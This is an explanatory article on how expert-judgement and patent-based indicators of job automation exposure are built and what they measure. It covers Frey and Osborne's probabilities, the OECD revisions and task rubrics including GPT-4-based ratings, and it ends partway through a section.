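# Expert-judgement and patent-based indicators of automation: what each measures and how each relates to the spread of technology

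## How a machine's ability becomes an effect on jobs

Automation exposure indicators are scores that economists give occupations to show how much machines could affect the work people do in them. Most are based on either expert judgement or patents. For expert-judgement indicators, specialists, survey respondents or, more recently, language models judge whether a machine could do a job or its tasks. For patent-based indicators, researchers match the texts of patents to descriptions of work and count how many patents are relevant to each job. Governments use both kinds to try to predict which workers new technology will affect, and economists compare them with later changes in employment and wages.

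Expert-judgement and patent-based indicators can place the same job at opposite ends of their scales. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) used expert judgements on 70 occupations and a statistical model to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. In *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution*, Meindl, Frank and Mendonça (2021) scored occupations by the number of recent digital patents whose text resembles the job's tasks. People who cut and trim meat, poultry and fish have a probability of 0.94 in the first study but a patent score of 2.58 in the second, the lowest of more than 900 occupations, where the highest score is 6.13. Travel agents have a low probability (0.099) and a high patent score (5.77), as do network and computer systems administrators (0.03 and 5.72).

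This contrast arises partly because Meindl and colleagues count only patents in fields that a European Patent Office study assigned to the "fourth industrial revolution" (4IR), a label for the current wave of connected devices, data systems and AI. A patent on a better mechanical blade would not raise the meat cutters' score. Manual work in general has attracted many older, non-4IR patents, so 2.58 does not mean that nobody has invented machines for cutting meat. The rest of the contrast comes from the kind of evidence used. Frey and Osborne's number is a judgement about what machines could do, while the patent score is a tally of what inventors have filed, and neither measures actual changes in people's jobs.

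### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Machines usually take over parts of a job, not all of it. Economists therefore describe an occupation as a bundle of tasks, where a task is a "unit of work that produces output". For example, a barber shampoos hair, sterilises scissors and recommends lotions, and a machine that sterilises scissors leaves the other two tasks to the barber.

Most researchers take their lists of tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. It describes each occupation through about 20 to 40 tasks, written as short statements such as "Perform visual inspections of finished products". It also records the abilities, skills and knowledge each job requires and its working conditions. O\*NET has more than 20,000 task statements in total, which it groups into about 2,000 broader work activities. Each task has an importance weight, which rates how essential it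 is to the occupation.

The weights turn task scores into a job score. If an occupation has *n* tasks, with scores *s* and weights *w*, its exposure is the weighted average:

E = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rater scores three of a barber's tasks, giving sterilising scissors 0.9, recommending lotions 0.6 and shampooing 0.1, and that their importance weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted scores add up to 1.02 and the weights to 1.8, so the barber's exposure is 1.02 divided by 1.8, or 0.57. Because the weights measure importance and not hours, this does not mean machines could save 57 percent of a barber's day. The same calculation applies whether the task score *s* is a rating or, as in Meindl and colleagues' work, the logarithm of a patent count. It does not apply to Frey and Osborne's study, in which experts judged whole occupations.

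The O\*NET database describes American jobs, and people with the same job title may do quite different work in another country. It also lists the tasks in jobs as they stand, so it misses changes in how people organise work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, points out in its brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) that past technologies mostly brought such changes and seldom replaced existing tasks one for one.

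An exposure score measures how much a technology could affect a job. The technology may replace the worker, help the worker or do some of each, so a high score does not mean that workers will lose out. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), concludes that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

### From a demonstration to a payroll

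Several steps lie between a machine's ability and a change in employment, and each can take years or fail. The table traces these steps for the inspection task from O\*NET, using an imagined camera system that finds scratched parts, and lists the most direct evidence for each step.

| Stage | In the example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated ability | A laboratory shows that software can find scratches in photographs of parts | Expert-judgement indicators |
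| Invention | An engineer files a patent on an automatic inspection device | Patent-based indicators |
| Product on sale | A supplier offers a system that works reliably on a factory floor | None of the indicator families directly |
| Adoption by firms | A maker of car parts installs it | Observed-use indicators, such as purchase records and firm surveys |
| Spread across an industry | Most of its competitors install it too | Observed-use indicators, repeated over time |
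| Change in employment and wages | Parts makers employ fewer inspectors, or more, at different pay | Employment and wage statistics |

Meindl and colleagues use image recognition to illustrate the gap between ability and invention. Software may recognise images very well before anyone has devised a tool that helps a particular worker with a particular task. Many patented technologies never reach commercial scale, and those that do can take a long time, as with machine learning, which existed for decades before it was mature enough to sell widely.

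Once a product is on sale, a factory manager compares its price with the inspectors' wages, and where wages are low, buying it may not be worthwhile. The ILO notes that exposure scores contain no information on relative wages. Laws, ethical objections and social habits also affect how fast firms adopt a technology. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise the prevailing measures for rating whether automation is feasible while ignoring the factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens.

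It is uncertain how long a machine's ability takes to affect jobs, but the estimates are long. Meindl and colleagues find that the effect of 4IR patents on job growth appears 10 to 20 years after filing. They cite earlier work by Kogan and colleagues, who found the largest effects five to 20 years after filing, and by Webb, who argues that the delay can run to decades. All of these are averages over technologies that spread under very different conditions, and new software that needs no factory floor may well spread faster.

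The stages do not always happen in the same order either. Much commercial AI, and nearly all open-source software, reaches users without a patent, so a technology can spread widely with almost no patents on record. Some raters judge what machines can do today and others judge what they might do in ten or twenty years, so a rating can come well before any demonstration.

### Why fewer tasks can mean more workers

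Even after a technology has spread through an industry, its effect on employment can be positive or negative. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, trace the effect through three channels. Displacement is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction, because automation lowers costs, and cheaper output can raise the demand for the workers who do the remaining tasks. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

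A hypothetical repair trade shows how they combine. It employs 100 workers, who complete 100 orders a day. Each order consists of eight one-hour tasks, so a worker finishes one order in an eight-hour day. The wage is $25 an hour, there are no other costs, and the customer pays $200 per order.

Now machines take over four of the eight tasks, at $20 an order. Labour per order falls to four hours, or $100, and if the shops compete, the price falls to $120. If customers still place 100 orders, the trade needs only 50 workers, which is the full displacement effect.

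But customers respond to a price cut of 40 percent. If orders rise to 220 a day, the trade needs 220 × 4 = 880 hours of work a day, or 110 workers. Employment in the job has risen by a tenth even though machines now do half of its tasks. Suppose the machines also need one technician for every 20 daily orders, paid for out of the machine charge. That adds 11 people doing new work, for a total of 121. Official statistics would probably put the technicians in a different occupation, so a researcher who followed only the original job would count 110 workers.

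The result reverses if customers respond less strongly. If orders rise only to 140, the trade needs 70 workers and seven technicians. Customers then spend $16,800 a day on repairs instead of $20,000. The remaining $3,200 goes to another trade, which may hire because of it, but any jobs added there would not appear in a study of repair workers alone.

The general rule for the job itself is short. If machines take a share *a* of the hours that each order needs, then

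workers after / workers before = (1 − a) × (orders after / orders before)

With *a* at one half, orders must more than double for employment to grow. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each one percent cut in price. If the elasticity is constant, it must be about 1.36 for a price cut from $200 to $120 to double orders. Employment grows if the elasticity is higher than that and shrinks if it is lower. This assumes that the shops pass the saving on to customers. If they keep the $80 as profit, orders stay at 100 and half the repair workers lose their jobs.

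The exposure score is the same in every version of this example, because machines took over four of the eight tasks each time. An exposure score therefore cannot predict employment without information about demand, prices and new tasks.

Automation's effect on employment has differed between economies. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. For Europe, Meindl and colleagues cite work by Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, who found that computers replaced many workers but the productivity effect more than offset the losses.

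The scores are also harder to interpret because machines can get better at tasks they already do, which economists call deepening. This raises productivity without displacing more workers, yet it may generate as many patents as a machine that takes over new tasks. Wages are a further complication because they need not follow employment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that pay can rise when a technology removes the easy tasks and leaves the expert ones. When it puts expert skills within reach of more people, more people can compete for the jobs, and pay can fall even as employment grows.

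### What Meindl and colleagues claim for patents

Meindl and colleagues place their patent score closer to effects on jobs than expert ratings are. They say ratings capture potential, meaning what machines could do once the technology is fully in place, while their score "aims to reflect actual technology maturity (diffusion)". In their abstract, they drop the qualification and claim "actual technology diffusion". They do not offer the score as a forecast of how many jobs machines will take.

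One paper compares six indicators in a table and classifies each by the stage of diffusion it represents. It lists its own score and an AI score that Webb built from patents under "current diffusion". It lists a score that Felten, Raj and Seamans derived from progress in AI research under "possibly near future diffusion", and three scores of automation potential, including Frey and Osborne's, under "possible future diffusion".

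They argue that patents document what existing technology can currently do. A patent office grants a patent only for something new and useful, so many patents around a task are evidence that people have worked out how to apply machines to it, whereas a rating is only somebody's opinion that they might. The ILO accepts much of this argument. It credits patent-based measures with focusing on existing technologies that firms could adopt, but concludes that such measures "primarily track innovation, not adoption".

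Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself, which doesn't separate maturity from diffusion. Maturity is how far a technology has moved from a demonstrated ability to a reliable product on sale. Diffusion is its spread across the people and firms that could use it, and even a fully mature technology can have hardly any users.

On the narrower reading, a travel agent's score of 5.77 means that inventors have worked intensively on the job's tasks and that usable tools probably exist. The wider reading adds that travel agencies are already using those tools. That is a much stronger claim, and only records of what firms have bought and what workers use can confirm it.

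## Rating whole occupations: the Frey and Osborne method and its revisions

Frey and Osborne's probabilities are the best-known example of what Meindl and colleagues call automation potential. *The Future of Employment* came out as a working paper in 2013 and was published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2017. It had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019, according to Coelli and Borland's critique, *Behind the headline number* (2019). The paper is famous for its estimate that 47 percent of US employment is at high risk of computerisation. Later researchers started from the same expert judgements and estimated 9 or 10 percent. The estimates differ because the researchers used different steps to turn those judgements into a final percentage.

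### Seventy yes-or-no labels

In early 2013 Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, held a workshop with machine-learning specialists in Oxford's engineering department. The group read the O\*NET job descriptions and task lists of 70 occupations, chosen because they felt most confident about rating them, and labelled each occupation 1 or 0. They gave a 1 only if they thought that the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of the job's tasks, "conditional on the availability of big data", in the wording of the question. They allowed for some simplification of the work, such as a builder assembling parts in a factory instead of on a building site.

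Of the 70 occupations, 37 got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, paralegals and accountants. The other 33 got a 0, including clergy, plumbers, hairdressers, waiters and surgeons.

Frey and Osborne did not want to rely on these judgements alone, because other researchers often cannot replicate such ratings and a rater may unknowingly bend them to fit a belief. So they added nine O\*NET ratings that exist for every occupation. The nine stand for three "bottlenecks", meaning kinds of work that engineers were unlikely to automate within the next decade or two:

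| Bottleneck | O\*NET ratings that represent it |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; how often the job means working in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Each rating gives the level of an ability that a job demands, except the one for cramped spaces, where O\*NET rates how often the job involves them. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges into crates quickly requires a medium level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

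### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

With nine ratings, each occupation becomes a point in a space with nine axes. Frey and Osborne then used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that assumes that points close together have similar values. To score an unlabelled occupation, it looks at the 70 labelled points and gives the nearest ones the most influence. A job whose ratings resemble those of cashiers and data entry keyers, both labelled 1, gets a high score. The score *f* can be any number, positive or negative, and a logistic curve turns it into a probability:

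P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. If an occupation resembles none of the 70 labelled occupations, the labels have little effect on its score and its probability stays near 0.5.

Logistic regression, a simpler method, gives each rating one fixed weight, so an extra point of originality always changes *f* by the same amount. The Gaussian process lets that amount vary, so originality can matter a great deal in jobs with little social contact and hardly at all elsewhere, if the labels show that pattern.

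To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations, predicted the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times. They measured its performance by the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen job labelled 1 above a randomly chosen job labelled 0. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Their classifier averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression.

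The high AUC shows only that the labels are consistent with the nine ratings. If the workshop had wrongly labelled every clerical job a 1, the classifier would have reproduced the mistake and the AUC would still have been high. The test is also easier than classifying the other 632 occupations, which include all the doubtful cases, because the workshop labelled only the 70 it found clear-cut.

The classifier also gave new probabilities to the 70 labelled jobs, because Frey and Osborne treated their own labels as imperfect measurements. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), a reply to their critics, Osborne and Frey give the example of waiters. The experts had labelled waiters 0, but the job's ratings resemble those of jobs labelled 1, so the classifier put it among the automatable occupations. They regard the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the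 classifier was right. That seems generous, because one such chain shows only that some restaurants can do without waiters, as self-service canteens had long done. It doesn't show that a machine can do everything a waiter does.

### How a cut-off makes a headline

Finally, Frey and Osborne sorted the 702 occupations into high risk (a probability above 0.7), medium risk (0.3 to 0.7) and low risk (below 0.3). They then added up the workers in each band, using 2010 employment figures that cover about 138 million jobs, or 97 percent of the US total. They found 47 percent of employment in the high band, 19 percent in the medium band and 33 percent in the low band.

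An invented economy of 100 workers shows what this step does to the numbers.

| Occupation | Workers | Probability | High risk at a cut-off of 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Packers | 25 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Cooks | 15 | 0.68 | No |
| Repairers | 10 | 0.40 | No |
| Nurses | 30 | 0.05 | No |

The clerks and packers make up 45 percent of the workforce, so the headline figure is 45 percent. A cut-off of 0.75 excludes the packers and lowers the figure to 20 percent. A cut-off of 0.65 adds the cooks and raises it to 60 percent. The jobs and machines are the same in all three versions. Multiplying each group's workers by its probability and adding the results gives another summary of the table, 52.7 workers.

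The real figures are less jumpy because most of the 702 occupations lie near 0 or 1, but the cut-off still matters. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of US jobs above different cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Share of US jobs above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% |

Coelli and Borland's figure at 0.7 is slightly above 47 percent because they counted only employees. Frey and Osborne give no reason for preferring 0.7, and Coelli and Borland consider any choice arbitrary. The 47 percent is therefore the share of American workers whose occupations have at least a 70 percent chance of belonging with the 37 that the workshop labelled 1.

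### Nine percent from the same judgements

Rating a whole occupation gives everyone in it the same score. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that workers with the same job title do different things, and that many people in high-risk occupations spend part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. They therefore scored individual workers, using the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks people what they do at work.

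The survey contains no judgements about machines, so Arntz and colleagues borrowed Frey and Osborne's. They gave each American respondent the probability of his or her occupation. However, their data recorded occupations only in broad groups, each covering several of the 702, so one clerk might have five or six candidate probabilities. They dealt with this in a loop:

1. Enter each worker once for every candidate probability, with equal weights.
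2. Run a regression that predicts the probability from the worker's tasks and other characteristics.
3. Give more weight to the candidates that lie close to the prediction, and run the regression again.
4. Stop when the weights no longer change.

The prediction from the last regression is the worker's own score. Two clerks in the same office can now have different scores if one spends the day persuading clients. Jobs score lower if they require more education, cooperation or influencing others, and higher if they involve a lot of selling, exchanging information or working with the hands.

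Arntz and colleagues kept the cut-off of 0.7, and only 9 percent of US workers reached it. They applied the American regression to the other countries in the survey. The average for all 21 countries is also 9 percent, with a range from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. Few workers reach the cut-off because most scores are now in the middle of the scale instead of clustered at the two ends.

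They illustrate the point with bookkeeping clerks, to whom Frey and Osborne give a 0.98 probability of automation. Only 24 percent of these clerks work without any group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whose probability is 0.92, only 4 percent do. But contact with people does not always protect a job. Frey and Osborne had already pointed out that self-service technology has replaced much of cashiers' work, even though cashiers deal with customers face to face.

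In 2018 the OECD published a second revision, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*, which stays closer to the original method. It uses the 70 labels rather than the 702 probabilities. Quintini (2019) explained in a talk that they used Canada's part of the survey because it records occupations in enough detail to identify workers in the labelled occupations. They gave each of these workers the label of their occupation, estimated how the labels relate to survey questions that resemble the three bottlenecks, and used these estimates to score workers in 32 countries.

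About 14 percent of jobs in those countries score above 0.7, a share that IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) puts at more than 66 million workers. Another 32 percent score between 0.5 and 0.7. The share above 0.7 ranges from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia, and is 10 percent in the United States. Quintini attributes about 70 percent of the differences between countries to workers doing different tasks within the same industry, and 30 percent to countries having different mixes of industries.

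| Study | What gets a score | Where the judgements come from | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 702 US occupations | The 70 labels | 47% in the US |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual workers in 21 countries | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 9% in the US, 9% on average |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Individual workers in 32 countries | The 70 labels, attached to Canadian workers | 10% in the US, 14% overall |

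The technology news site GeekWire reported that the second OECD study drew on 4,656 individual observations, compared with Frey and Osborne's 70 data points. The additional observations describe workers' tasks, and the study still relied on the same 70 judgements about whether occupations could be automated. The agreement between the 9 and 10 percent figures is therefore not independent confirmation. The same is true of Temizel's master's thesis, *Who is at risk of automation?* (2020), which repeated the exercise, comparing several countries' samples as the starting point, and again reached 14 percent overall and 10 percent for the United States.

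### Do colleagues differ, or is the survey too blunt?

Osborne and Frey replied to both studies in 2018. Their most obvious objection was that Arntz and colleagues' regression includes sex, education and income, so it rates a female taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven for decades, which makes no sense. They add that the second OECD study may have found a larger share of jobs at risk because it dropped these variables. The figures for the United States suggest that this made little difference, since the first study found 9 percent and the second 10 percent. The studies' overall averages, 9 and 14 percent, cover different sets of countries.

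Osborne and Frey mainly object that work cannot vary enough within an occupation to lower the estimate from 47 percent to 14. One truck driver's work is much like another's, they argue, so all drivers are exposed once autonomous trucks arrive. Where tasks do vary, firms can standardise them to suit the machine. Farm labourers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted tractors. Osborne and Frey also complain that the OECD never published the spread of scores within each occupation, a criticism Frey repeated to the *New Statesman* two years later.

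Coelli and Borland disagree with Frey and Osborne on most points, but they also doubt that differences between colleagues explain the 9 percent. They attribute the figure mostly to the data, which sort workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and cover a limited set of tasks. Suppose two occupations of equal size have automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. If they are scored separately, half of the workers are above 0.7 and so at high risk. If the survey cannot distinguish the two occupations, the best prediction for every worker is the average, 0.65, and the share at high risk falls to zero, even though everyone within each occupation does the same work.

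Nedelkoska and Quintini used detailed Canadian codes, which remove part of this problem, and still found low shares. But their regression has to distinguish between jobs using a limited set of survey answers, which also pushes scores towards the middle. According to Osborne and Frey, the median job in the study has a 0.48 probability of automation.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 makes the gap between the two methods look much smaller. In the 32 countries, 46 percent of jobs score above 0.5 (the 14 and 32 percent combined), compared with 64 percent in Coelli and Borland's recalculation for the United States. The comparison is rough because it covers different countries, but the estimates differ far less on how automatable work is in general than on how many jobs are extreme cases.

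Osborne and Frey propose to settle the matter by checking which model better predicts labels it has not seen, and theirs does. But the labels are for whole occupations. If a regression gives one unusual truck driver a lower score than the others, this counts as an error, even if that driver's job is harder to automate. Settling the question would take judgements about individual jobs, which none of the three studies collected.

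### Objections to the labels

The results of every revision depend on the workshop's labels. Coelli and Borland went through the 70 labelled occupations and found labels that are hard to defend. Accountants and auditors got a 1, meaning that machines could do all of their tasks, yet their O\*NET task list includes interviewing workers about compliance with the law, conferring with company officials and recommending changes in how a business operates. Frey and Osborne do not explain how they combined the specialists' opinions into one label, so nobody can reconstruct why the group agreed on this one.

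Coelli and Borland also criticise the question the group was asked. The group had to assume that big data would be available, which left out the work of gathering information, a large part of many professional jobs. Thirteen of the jobs labelled 1 are non-routine and mainly mental, and in 12 of them "getting information" has an average or above-average O\*NET rating. Coelli and Borland also suspect that machine-learning specialists overestimate machine learning, much as surgeons have overestimated the benefits of their own treatments. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence about the people in the group.

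Their most damaging finding is that jobs needing a lot of manual dexterity have higher automation probabilities in Frey and Osborne's own results, even though dexterity is supposed to be a bottleneck to automation. The average manual dexterity rating is 22 in the low-risk band, 34 in the medium band and 36 in the high band. The creative and social ratings fall as risk rises, as expected, with originality dropping from 51 in the low band to 32 in the high band.

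The odd pattern arises partly because manual jobs tend to rate low on originality and social skills, which raises their probabilities. But the three manipulation ratings are also unrelated to the original 70 labels, and the pattern largely remained when Coelli and Borland replaced the Gaussian process with simpler models. They conclude that the labelling is probably at fault. They add that a true bottleneck should be enough on its own to keep a job's probability low, and it is unclear whether the classifier can represent that.

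The meat cutters' probability of 0.94 looks less credible because Frey and Osborne say that robots handle irregular objects badly, and cutting up carcasses is largely that kind of work.

The labels and bottlenecks also date from 2013. Frey and Osborne expected originality to protect scientists, engineers and designers from automation, and found that well-paid jobs were the safest. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe how easily AI can now take on advanced coding, writing, analysis and design, and report that exposure models published since 2020 tend to give higher scores to better-paid jobs.

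### Potential or prediction

Frey and Osborne describe the high-risk jobs as automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They estimated what machines could do, and state that they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would automate. They left out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and did not forecast how long engineers would need to overcome the bottlenecks. Their estimate would therefore not be wrong on its own terms if the United States still had millions of cashiers in 2033.

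The "decade or two" does not come from the calculation either. The workshop's question was about existing equipment, and nothing in the classifier refers to time. Yet *The Future of Employment* goes further and treats the probability scale as "a rough timeline", in which high-probability jobs are automated "relatively soon" and, after a plateau, a second wave follows once engineers solve the creative and social bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland reject this reading and attribute the clusters near 0 and 1 to the logistic curve and the nearly even split of the labels. Osborne and Frey's 2018 article had already explained the clusters differently, as a reflection of the classifier's well-founded confidence, but confidence about which label fits a job does not show when the job will be automated.

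In 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and only estimated how exposed existing jobs were. Two years later, Frey again distinguished jobs at risk from jobs that firms will automate, this time for the *New Statesman*, but also called the study the "most methodologically solid prediction out there". The narrower description fits the method better, but it makes the estimates harder to test. Frey and Osborne concede that one can judge whether an occupation was truly computerisable only after someone has computerised it. Until then, one cannot tell a wrong probability from one that is merely early. Coelli and Borland therefore asked only whether high-probability jobs had grown more slowly than others, and found that the probabilities added nothing to older measures of routine work.

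Osborne and Frey defend their 47 percent figure by comparing it with the decline of farm work. More than 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now, so someone rating jobs in 1900 might have arrived at a similar number. The comparison makes 47 percent look reasonable as a statement about potential, but the move out of farming took most of a century, not a decade or two.

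## Rating tasks and abilities: from expert rubrics to language models as raters

Frey and Osborne's critics could not settle how much of each job machines might take over, because they too started from judgements about whole occupations. Other researchers have rated smaller units: the tasks in a job, O\*NET's broader work activities, or the abilities that a job demands. Four of their instruments cover the main approaches, and each uses a different question. The raters range from AI specialists to casual online workers, and one of the raters in the most widely used instrument is a language model.

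### Suitability for machine learning

In *What can machine learning do?* (*Science*, 2017), the economist Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Mitchell listed properties that make a task suitable for machine learning. They argued that machine learning does well when a task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, many digital examples exist, and occasional mistakes are tolerable. It does badly when the task requires long chains of reasoning or special dexterity, or when someone needs an explanation of the result.

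A year later they and the economist Rock turned the list into a rubric of 23 statements and applied it to the O\*NET work activities. For each activity, raters marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with each statement. The average mark is the activity's score for "suitability for machine learning" (SML). Tasks take the scores of the activities they belong to, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance as in the barber example.

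Experts wrote the rubric, but workers on an online crowdsourcing platform applied it, so Steele and Cruz list SML among the crowd-sourced measures. Crowd workers can apply the rubric because it splits one hard question into 23 easier ones. A rater needs no knowledge of neural networks to judge whether a task calls for dexterity. But the score is an average, so high ratings on other statements can offset a weakness that should be disqualifying, such as a lack of digital data.

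The averaging also narrows the range of scores. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) found in *GPTs are GPTs* that SML scores across 750 occupations ranged only from 2.60 to 3.55, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Because the scores are so close, small differences in the ratings can move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

### Ten applications and 52 abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans use abilities rather than tasks. The 2021 version of their index pairs ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation, speech recognition and strategy games, with the 52 abilities that O\*NET rates for every occupation, such as oral comprehension and finger dexterity. Respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged which abilities each application relates to. The average of their answers gives each of the 520 pairs a relatedness *x* between 0 and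 1.

The exposure of ability *j* is the sum of its relatedness to the ten applications:

Aⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + x₁₀ⱼ

The exposure of occupation *k* is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

Eₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

L is the level of the ability that the occupation needs, and I is the ability's importance to the occupation. Both come from O\*NET. As an invented example, suppose a job uses only two abilities. Oral comprehension has an exposure of 6 and a weight (L × I) of 16, and finger dexterity has an exposure of 2 and a weight of 8. The job's score is (6 × 16 + 2 × 8) / 24, or 4.67. If the weights were swapped, the score would be 3.33.

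The formula does not measure how well AI performs. A rating that links image recognition to near vision doesn't show whether a machine could take over work that needs good eyesight. All ten applications also count equally, so recognising the instruments in a piece of music has the same weight in the sum as language modelling. Meindl and colleagues classify this index under possible near-future diffusion, but its inputs have no dates attached.

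### What specialists think machines can do now

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, returned to specialists and surveyed 156 academics and industry experts, mostly in machine learning, robotics and computer science. Osborne had also helped to run the Oxford workshop. The team asked, "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" Experts could answer that a task was not automatable (1), mostly not automatable (2), mostly automatable with a human still needed (3) or completely automatable (4), or that they were unsure.

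The experts saw occupations in sets of five, each with its five most important tasks, and gave 4,599 ratings in all. Duckworth and colleagues combined the ratings using a statistical method that estimates each expert's reliability from how often they agree with the others, and gives more weight to the more reliable experts. This improves on the Oxford workshop's unexplained labels.

The rated tasks came from 70 occupations, so a Gaussian process, the method Frey and Osborne had used, estimated scores for the rest of O\*NET's 2,067 detailed work activities. An occupation's score is the importance-weighted average of its activities' scores. The mean activity score is 2.65, slightly on the automatable side of the scale. The score of 3.82 for "Route mail to correct destinations" is plausible, but 3.38 for "Advise others on ways to improve processes or products" is hard to believe given the technology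 of 2019.

O\*NET rates skills, knowledge and abilities for occupations, not tasks, so Duckworth and colleagues gave each task the ratings of its occupation. The model can therefore distinguish two activities only by which occupations perform them, which partly explains its limited accuracy. It predicted the experts' rating to within half a point in 64.5 percent of cases. Giving every activity the average rating would have done so in 57.5 percent, so individual scores for activities that no expert rated are not very reliable.

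Even so, this survey complicates the contrast that Meindl and colleagues draw between expert ratings and patents. Its experts judged the present rather than future potential, so their ratings, like a count of recent patents, concern technology that already exists.

### Halving the time a task takes

The scores of Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, are now the usual starting point for studies of language models and jobs. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call them "a central empirical input to the future of work debate". The scores are based on whether access to a large language model would at least halve the time a worker of average expertise needs for a task, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

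| Class | Meaning | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model cannot halve the time, or the task needs a lot of contact in person | Adjusting, cleaning or repairing products after inspection |
| E1 | A chatbot alone can halve the time | Applying computing theory to create new technology |
| E2 | A chatbot alone cannot, but software built around the model could | Prescribing medication for allergies |
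| E3 | The model could do it together with a system that views and creates images | Reading text from PDFs |

Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 into E2 in their analyses. They chose a threshold of half partly because raters would find it easy to apply, and they describe it as somewhat arbitrary. The rubric has raters assume a model that can take in 2,000 words and has no facts from the past year. An E1 rating is therefore a judgement about the chatbots of 2023, when the study appeared.

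Three scores summarise an occupation. Alpha (α) is the share of its tasks in E1. Beta (β) is alpha plus half the share in E2, and the third score is alpha plus all of that share. The 2023 paper calls the third score zeta, but later work usually calls it gamma (γ). *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), for example, writes β = α + ½(γ − α). The weight of one half is a convention for crediting software that nobody has built yet, and it has a large effect on the results.

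Survey researchers, who design questionnaires and analyse the answers, have the highest β of any occupation in the human ratings, 84.4 percent, and an α of 75.0 percent. A job with 16 equally weighted tasks, of which 12 are E1, three are E2 and one is E0, gives exactly these figures:

α = 12 / 16 = 0.750

β = (12 + ½ × 3) / 16 = 0.844

γ = (12 + 3) / 16 = 0.938

For many other results, Eloundou and colleagues give the tasks that O\*NET marks as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. If four of the 12 E1 tasks were supplemental and the rest of the job core, the weights would total 28. The E1 tasks would contribute 20 and the E2 tasks three, half their weight of six, so β would fall to 23/28, or 0.82. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, instead weight tasks by shares of working time, estimated from O\*NET's questions about how often workers do each task. This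 brings the score closer to measuring how much of a worker's day is exposed.

The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 estimates that about 1.8 percent of jobs have more than half of their tasks exposed to a plain chatbot, or just over 46 percent when complementary software is included. The 2023 version lists 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including meat, poultry and fish cutters, whom Frey and Osborne put in their high-risk band.

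### People against GPT-4

Eloundou and colleagues used two kinds of rater, people and an early version of GPT-4. For the human ratings, they labelled the plainly physical activities themselves and gave the others to contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier models for OpenAI. The contractors knew language models well but, as the researchers acknowledge, did not come from a wide range of occupations.

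The human raters usually did not know which occupation they were rating, because they mainly labelled general work activities. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino worker who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails a confirmation. GPT-4 rated each task together with its occupation. The team had adjusted the prompt to agree better with a sample of their own labels, so some of the agreement between human and model ratings comes from that adjustment.

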